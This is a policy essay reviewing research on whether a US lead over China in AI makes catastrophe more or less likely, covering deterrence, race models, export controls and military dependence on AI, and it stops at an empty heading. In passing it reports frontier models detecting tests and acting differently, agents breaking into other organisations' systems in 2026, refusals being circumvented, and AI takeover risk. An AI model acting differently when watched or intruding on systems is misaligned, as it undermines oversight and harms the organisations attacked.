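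Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these difficulties. They recommend that states agree in advance on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities to limit deaths, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them to make mistaken attacks less likely. They also admit that setting thresholds for escalation and watching rivals' projects are among the hardest parts of the plan. Their measures might work between governments that already trusted each other a little, but they give a government no reason to take the first step. A leader that opened its data centres to rivals would also help them copy its methods and choose their targets.

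The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises a different objection. A nuclear attack doesn't protect the attacker from retaliation, whereas the first country to deploy AGI might gain an almost permanent advantage. Each side would then have a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other did. This objection is strong if AGI brings sudden dominance, but much weaker if the follower reaches the same level within months.

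MAIM is therefore unlikely to be a reliable deterrent, but sabotage could still happen. A government may think a covert cyberattack is worth trying if it has even a small chance of success, and an attack that fails to stop the leading country can still harm it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence before China does, through an effort like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue that this plan defeats itself. Its supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a war to stop it.

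China would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. It could use cyberweapons or conventional missiles in a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, and hope that the United States would limit its response too. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. But the players had nothing real to lose, so the game is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

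According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But the argument for racing assumes that it does.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. Given the size of the project, this is unlikely.
- China might believe that it has a good chance of winning the race. The race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

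Espionage worsens the dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States pays for a project that also helps China, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Security against theft can even make an attack easier, because when a government gathers its best chips and people in a few guarded places, its enemies need to hit fewer targets.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a country that avoided war would face two more dangers. It might lose control of an AI system that could defeat the world's armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

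The argument is persuasive as a criticism of a crash programme to build superintelligence, but it applies much less to ordinary leadership in AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also think other governments could easily tell the two apart. That is doubtful now, because several American companies sell AI products to the public while openly trying to build AI that surpasses people. China might see an ordinary commercial lead as the start of the superintelligence project it fears.

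Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists these last two payoffs the other way round, which would contradict their explanation.)

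With these payoffs, a country needs very little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so holding back is better whenever *t* is above 1/9. But the example assumes that winning alone is worth only 2, because the winner would face war, loss of control and tyranny. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about how much winning alone is worth.

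Another of their examples shows how the risk of war could change a government's decision. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it with equally bad results for America. A government that cares only about national survival would build it. If building it also carried a 12 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 21 percent, and holding back would be slightly safer.

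### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States tries to stay ahead without frightening its rivals into an attack. It would show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. They argue that this would serve American interests, because even winning a war against a country as strong as China would do the United States enormous harm. The United States sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

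A promise alone would achieve little, for two reasons. First, consequences that restrain a country today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. Second, a government's aims can change (the type-shift problem). Voters may elect a new president, or the present one may become more aggressive once domination is possible. China could therefore still be afraid even if it believed that American leaders were sincere.

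A government can try to make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. The table lists the kinds of costly signal that Patell and Guest consider.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey limits | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
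| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Chips held in another country | The cost may be too small to matter |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one has. It would willingly accept these costs to show goodwill, wait until it was strong enough and then break its promise. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but it must be at least as large as the gain from aggression. In the worked example, a leader that became completely dominant could take the follower's share, worth 4, or 40 percent of everything at stake, so the penalty would have to be at least 4. A penalty that large would work without revealing the leader's intentions, because even an aggressive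 leader would be better off keeping its promise.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make aggression difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI that can't design devastating weapons, or AI that refuses to do so even when the president orders it. Either would reassure China completely if China could be sure of it. But users can often get around a model's refusals, and AI with general abilities tends to have dangerous ones too. China would need to inspect the AI systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI that passed every inspection could still invent an ordinary technology with military uses or help build a less restricted successor.

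Some weaker measures are available now. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and tighten its oversight of covert action. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of its most secret AI weapons from most of the members of Congress who oversee it. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such steps can backfire, because new rules for AI weapons may lead China to think the weapons are nearly ready.

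Their more ambitious ideas are far outside normal policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that shut down its own military data centres if it strikes first. An enemy that fooled such systems could leave the United States defenceless. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that the United States should accept limits like these.

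Reassuring a rival is easier when the rival is uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. Suppose China puts the chances of the first two at 50 percent each and the third at 80 percent. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent, which is above the one-in-six threshold in the worked example. If American restraint lowered the third figure to 60 percent, the chance of disaster would fall to 15 percent and China would be better off waiting. If China were certain about the first two, restraint would have to lower the third below one in six.

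Reassurance also only has to last until the rival catches up, if the rival expects to do so, as Patell and Guest point out. With China half a year behind, the United States would have to make a promise that China could believe for months, which is much easier than making one it could believe for decades.

American leaders often say things that encourage beliefs that make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Milder language would prove little because it is so easy to adopt, but encouraging those beliefs has no benefit.

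A leader can also prepare in case reassurance fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Spare data centres and backup power would reduce what a saboteur could gain, without requiring China to trust anyone. They would also help against criminals and accidents.

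### Would parity or trailing be safer?

A country that leads gives its rivals a reason to sabotage its AI projects, and a country far behind largely escapes that danger. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI, the most likely target is a follower that is about to catch up. The United States would be in that position if China reached AGI first and American companies were six months behind.

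A trailing United States might also be tempted to attack China, but it could restrict China's access to chips instead. A trailing China has fewer ways to slow its rival without sabotage, so an American lead is somewhat more likely to provoke sabotage than a Chinese one.

Parity would remove the fear of being far behind, but each country could still fear that the other was about to pull ahead. If both were racing towards superintelligence, each would have a reason to disrupt the other's work. Neither would have much to gain from an attack if both slowed down and each could check that the other had done so.

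## Does being ahead let a country be more careful, or push it to take more risks?

The main reason to think a lead helps safety is that it gives a country time to be careful. A country whose rivals are six months behind could spend three months making a dangerous model safer and still be ahead. But that would use up half its lead, so a country that wants above all to stay ahead will be reluctant to do it. Events in 2026 suggest that the heads of American AI companies might give up some of the lead to improve safety if their rivals did the same, while the White House would rather keep it.

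Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, argues that being ahead would let it be more careful. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work once AI begins to improve itself. Whether a leading country would do so depends on how large its lead is, how much it fears losing and what it expects its rival to do.

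### How the size of a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

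Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe success at 1. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for each loser, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

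Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

1. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*.

The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader would lose the race if it went above *d*/*e*, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level the leader chooses.

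| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Disaster if enmity is 0.25 | Disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

One way to interpret *d* is as the lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If that delay is 15 months, a six-month lead gives a *d* of 0.4, and the risk at an enmity of 0.5 is 20 percent. If the delay is 30 months, the same lead gives a *d* of only 0.2, and the risk is 60 percent. Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, so nobody can say how large a lead six months is.

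In this model a larger lead always helps, and parity is the most dangerous position. Trailing is worse than leading, because the follower would suffer the same disaster but has less influence over how careful the winner is. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both could commit to complete safety, these would rise to 1 and 0.5, so each would gain a great deal from an agreement it trusted.

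The result that disaster is certain at parity shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that the first AI settles everything and that each team chooses its precautions only once. Enmity would be much lower in a race for an ordinary advantage, because losing would be tolerable. Believing that AI will be decisive is therefore dangerous in itself, since the belief raises enmity whether or not it is true.

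Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a way of lowering enmity. In a "windfall clause", companies promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which makes losing the race less bad for them. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies consider money spent on those causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With an advantage of 0.2, this change alone lowers the risk of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. A leading country could make a similar offer to share its gains, but its rival would have to believe that it would keep the promise after winning.

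A country's lead can be longer than its top company's. The United States is about half a year ahead of China, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro only five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The top American company may therefore have almost no lead over its nearest rival, which is another American company. It can't use the national lead for safety by itself, because all the leading American companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

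More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If the teams know each other's capabilities and those capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk at an enmity of 0.5 rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

### Is it safer not to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared races in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, so a larger *µ* makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

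| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race, whereas a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut it. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning everyone else's can either raise or lower the risk. In the first row, where enmity is moderate, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

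These figures are averages over many possible races. In the second row, the risk is always 50 percent when the teams don't know the capabilities. When they know each other's capabilities, the risk is below 50 percent if the leader's advantage is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races, and above 50 percent in closer races. A country with a large lead might therefore want its rivals to know about it, at least if it intends to use the lead for safety.

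The United States and China can't go back to knowing nothing about each other's AI capabilities. Anyone can test the models that American companies sell and Chinese companies publish, and both governments can read the results. The governments know much less about models that companies use only internally.

### Does falling behind make a rival reckless?

A leader also has to consider how its lead affects the follower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better, and it can choose between a safer version and a more powerful one. A disaster would harm both states.

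If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower doesn't gamble, and the risk is lower than if it caught up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning, and catching up would make both countries safer. Stafford and colleagues compare the countries to runners. Those far behind give up and those level with the leader have little need to cheat, but a runner slightly behind might win by taking a short cut.

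China seems to be in that third runner's position, with good models that are half a year behind. If its leaders thought losing would be a catastrophe, the American lead could make them less careful. The same would be true of the United States if China led. This danger comes from the gap between them, so neither country can avoid it by being behind.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), but it is weaker than the title suggests. In the experiment, 338 people recruited online raced in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further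 round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, but a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people chose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and whether their general attitude to risk predicted their choices. They found neither effect. When they then explored the data for other patterns, the strongest was imitation. Among players who were level and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice almost doubled if their rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round.

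The effect of position was less clear. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk in the estimates.

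The rules of the game may also explain part of the pattern, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who was hopelessly behind therefore had little to fear from unsafe choices. In a real AI race, a disaster caused by either country could harm both. The experiment gives some reason to think that one side's carelessness makes the other careless, but we can't infer from it whether the Chinese government would become reckless because it was six months behind.

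### What racing could cost the leader

Racing could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and people can't stop them. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, but they can't easily see the aims behind that behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same good results. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect a test and sometimes act differently as a result, so passing one doesn't prove that a model is safe. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, but the respondents know the technology well.

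A race would leave less time for safety research and draw people and money away from it. It would also make the United States and China less willing to work on safety together. Even a single developer, the least cautious one, can determine what happens to everyone. If four developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one of them would release it.

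Only the extra risks a country takes to get ahead or stay there count as a cost of leading, because trailing carries risks too. An AI system that escaped control in China would also endanger Americans, and if the United States trailed, it would have less influence over how China built that system.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interests even if AGI would bring a decisive advantage. The possible catastrophes they list include an AI takeover, a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a series of disruptions that eventually causes society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as people come to rely on them. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others. If racing added just 3 percentage points to each of five independent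 risks, the total added risk would be about 14 percent.

Safety research is a reason to have the best models, but it isn't a reason to build the next generation as soon as possible. Supporters of racing have a good argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out fairly, that slowing AI progress would also slow safety research. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and those models might also do some of the research. But a leader could keep its best model in the laboratory and study it for several months before building the next one.

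Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that Washington would make safety an important goal once the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The record of companies is not much more encouraging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never kept the promise. As one of the leading companies at the time, OpenAI had as much room as almost anyone to be careful.

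### How much speed does caution cost?

The pressure to drop safety rules depends on the belief that they slow a country down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that dropping the rules won't bring the lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security that supporters promise.

Abiri says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so it makes no sense to give up lasting protection for a lead that soon disappears. Chinese models' lag of about half a year supports the same point. But a shorter lead also makes each month of delay matter more. A month of safety work uses up a sixth of a six-month lead and only a twenty-fourth of a two-year lead. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead could therefore conclude that the United States shouldn't accept any delay.

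Second, Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. His example is environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is weak, because those standards rewarded companies for inventing a different product, whereas a rule that requires months of testing mainly makes a company wait. Clear rules may attract investment, but even a well-designed pause in training delays a company's work.

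He is more convincing about rules that barely affect the speed of AI research. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This would protect Americans from some misuse of AI without delaying any training run. A government that rejects such rules to win the race gives up safety without gaining any speed.

Third, he argues that a country without safeguards gives its enemies better tools for propaganda and cyberattacks, makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually deploys AI it can't control. These harms don't depend on who is ahead. If both countries abandon their rules because each fears the other, the gap between them could stay the same while both face more danger.

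### What if only one country slows down?

The usual reply to calls for caution is that China would keep developing AI, so a careful America would lose the lead to a less careful rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each country whatever the other does. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

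| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 for each | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | 2 for each |

The numbers don't include the danger of racing itself. Suppose racing brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe that is worth 0 to everyone. If China holds back, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) to the United States and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is better if *p* is above 25 percent. If China races, holding back is worth 0, so the United States does better to race unless catastrophe is certain. A country should therefore hold back only if the danger is large enough and it trusts its rival to hold back too.

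Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a country that is certain to race. They think that China isn't certain to race and that American behaviour can influence its choice. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. A secret Chinese project might not be visible, but the United States should have better evidence than this before it races on the assumption that China is bound to.

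Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show more precisely when a leader would slow down. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only if the best AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

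Racing produces 1 − *g* more progress in each period than keeping pace with safety research. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both companies slow down, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of growth. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the risk that racing creates:

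- If the risk is below the first amount, the companies can't keep up a slower pace together.
- If it lies between the two, they may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above the second, always racing stops making sense, and a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did.

In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and a risk of 0.9 puts the companies in the middle range. A leader that slows down until a relentless rival catches up has an expected payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down alone lowers its expected payoff by only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. If the leader expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, it would slow down first.

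This agreement requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader slows down or stops until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader may wait longer before slowing down if its lead is valuable, and it will never slow down if safety research is too far behind. The agreement produces parity with weaker models on both sides. A government whose goal is to stay ahead would reject the agreement even if it would make its own country safer.

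Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies that care only about profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments should also care about the deaths and damage a disaster would cause, which makes slowing down more attractive. But they may fear domination by a rival much more than a company fears lower profits, which makes racing more attractive. The model can't show which of these matters more.

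### How hidden models undermine an agreement

Companies can break an agreement in secret, because they often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each company see its rival's progress only after a delay of *L* months. A company that breaks the agreement can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead worth *L*(1 − *g*) months of work at full speed, where *g* is how fast a company advances while doing safety research, as a fraction of full speed. If the delay is six months and *g* is one half, the lead is three months.

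The delay matters only when the risk of disaster is in the middle range, where the companies keep the agreement only if the delay is short. If the risk is low, they race even when they can see everything. If it is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is in each company's own interest, so none is tempted to hide a model.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside AI companies and report on models before release. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest in a different situation, where the teams have no agreement and information only shows them how desperate the race is. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that would slow down if they could check on each other. For such checks, the United States and China each need to know only whether the other is still racing, not what methods it uses.

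Evaluators inside American companies could reassure other American companies fairly soon. Evaluators would do much less to reassure the United States and China about each other, unless each government trusted the other country's evaluators.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The pauses show that leading AI companies will sometimes slow down for safety. But both companies were responding to failures that had already happened, and a pause for that reason is easier to justify to investors and staff than a pause to prevent a failure that may never happen.

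In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In July 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

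This is roughly what one would expect in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. The companies say they want to go more slowly, but each has reason to fear that the others would carry on. However, it is easy for them to support a slowdown in public, and doing so doesn't prove that they would keep to one when a rival was about to release a better model. Critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have also warned that government intervention could protect the companies that are already ahead. A slowdown that stopped smaller competitors from catching up would suit the leaders for reasons unrelated to safety.

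Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had taken a different position in August. Rendall and colleagues quote his call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". So even the leading American companies did not clearly agree that slowing down was desirable.

In September, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI under control. He treated the American lead as something to defend, insisting that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". But he is the person best placed to make all the American companies slow down together, which would let the country use its half-year lead for safety without any one company losing out to the others.

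## What does a country come to depend on when it relies on a lead?

The White House treats the American lead as something to defend, and governments and companies now make many decisions on the assumption that it will last. The US government restricts exports, expecting American chips to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Companies and armed forces hand work over to AI, and allies build services on American models. These choices could become liabilities if the lead shrank, the AI failed or the allies lost confidence, although a trailing country has dependencies of its own.

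### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which build many of those machines, have their own restrictions. With fewer chips, a Chinese lab can't run as many experiments, train such large models or serve as many customers. The controls work only while the chips China can't buy are much better than the ones it can make, so the restrictions on machines matter as much as those on chips.

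There is decent evidence that China is short of compute. American labs have many times as much, and in the forecast Anthropic cites, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

It is less clear how much of the lead in models comes from the controls. If a leading lab's compute triples every year, a sixteenfold advantage equals two and a half years of growth, yet Chinese models are only half a year behind. Distillation and published research presumably explain part of the difference. Even without controls, American labs would also have more chips than Chinese labs, because they have more money to spend.

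The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. With the 2022 rules, Washington tried to hold Chinese factories at about the 14-nanometre generation of chips (smaller numbers are more advanced). But in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The following May, China created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

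Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and he called US export controls a failure. He has a commercial interest in opposing the controls because they reduce Nvidia's sales, but Huawei can win the orders Nvidia loses.

The export controls can't be the whole cause of China's drive for self-reliance, because China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own chips. The ban on chip exports brings Chinese manufacturers more orders, but the ban on exporting chipmaking machines limits how many they can fill. Whether the controls help the leader overall depends on how soon it needs its advantage.

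Suppose that without controls China's compute would start at 100 units and double every year. With controls it starts at 25 but multiplies by 2.5 every year, because Chinese chipmakers have the home market to themselves. After three years China has 391 units instead of 800. It catches up with the path without controls after a little over six years, and after eight it has about 50 percent more compute than it would have had. In this example, the case for controls is stronger if the next three years settle the contest than if it lasts decades. The growth rates are invented, and if Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's, the faster growth assumed here hasn't begun.

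China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts.

The United States could still restrict China's access to chips even if China had the better models. But treating those controls as permanent would be dangerous. A government that had neglected research or adoption because it trusted the controls would have little else to rely on once Chinese chips were good enough to replace the restricted ones.

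### Armed forces that can't fight without AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, who taught at the US Naval War College, described another kind of dependence for CNAS (2016), before today's frontier models. Digital technology makes armed forces more lethal, but soldiers who give up older methods become unable to fight without it. An enemy that can disable their networks then has a strong reason to do so at the start of a war. The dependent country must either absorb a debilitating blow or strike first to keep its systems working.

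Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. In an article on military revolutions, she traces the instability to heavy dependence combined with weaknesses that an enemy can exploit, and warns that centralisation and reliance on data could make it worse. Frontier AI is both centralised and reliant on data, because it runs in a few very large data centres and is of little use to a commander without a steady flow of data.

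The table gives an invented example. The rival has a strength of 100 and relies so little on AI that an attack on its networks does no harm. The leader's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength.

| Leader's armed forces | Strength before an attack on their networks | Strength after it | Chance of winning if the leader strikes first | Chance of winning if the rival strikes first |
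|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use little AI | 110 | 110 | 52% | 52% |
| Depend on AI | 200 | 60 | 67% | 38% |
| Use AI but practise without it | 160 | 130 | 62% | 57% |

Armed forces that depend on AI are the strongest if nothing goes wrong. But they could lose 29 percentage points by waiting, so in a crisis their commanders would press for an early attack. The rival would know this and might attack even sooner. This pressure appears only when war already seems close, unlike the fear of long-term decline that leads to a preventive attack.

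Forces that practise working without AI lose about 5 points in the best case and gain 19 in the worst. That trade-off looks worthwhile, but it is hard to persuade an army to accept it. Schneider points out in *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* that such training takes time away from learning to use the technology better. She also defends some of the old equipment in American nuclear command and control, which is inefficient but harder to attack through a network.

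*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that whether attacks on networks bring war closer depends on geopolitical conditions. In calm times they can relieve pressure by letting states hurt each other without shooting, but in an acute crisis states are tempted to use the same tools to strike first. The American military's dependence on AI might therefore cause no trouble for years and then become a serious problem within days, for example in a confrontation over Taiwan.

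This vulnerability comes from using AI, so having weaker models doesn't protect a country from it. China, with its many industrial robots, would also have a lot to lose if an attacker got into the software that runs them. A country that relies on foreign AI is even worse off, because it may be unable to repair the system itself.

### What is left after the accidents

AI can also fail without an enemy causing it. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that AI's value to a country is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of firms already using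 AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint, and the use of it afterwards to a marathon in which each country's accidents slow it down. In his illustration, the runner-up in the sprint starts the marathon late but eventually overtakes the winner because its costs are 5 percent lower. How long this takes depends on how close the costs are to the benefits. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a month, and the follower starts six months after the leader.

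| Leader's monthly cost from incidents | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit | Follower's total overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 40.5 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 10.5 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 1 year |

If incidents cost the leader 102 a month, it loses 2 every month while the follower gains about 3, so the follower is better off from the beginning.

Better risk management can therefore quickly cancel a six-month lead only if AI does almost as much harm as good. Jackson himself describes the harm so far as fairly modest, and says it has fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused it. The leader could also match the follower's precautions. Jackson says neither the American nor the Chinese AI strategy treats risk management as a source of advantage, so either country could be the first to do so.

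Jackson also counts the usual advantages of following, such as learning from the leader's mistakes. But staying out doesn't protect a country if accidents spread across borders. In Jackson's worst case, a country that hardly uses AI suffers from other countries' accidents and has no benefits of its own to offset them.

### The June 2026 export-control order

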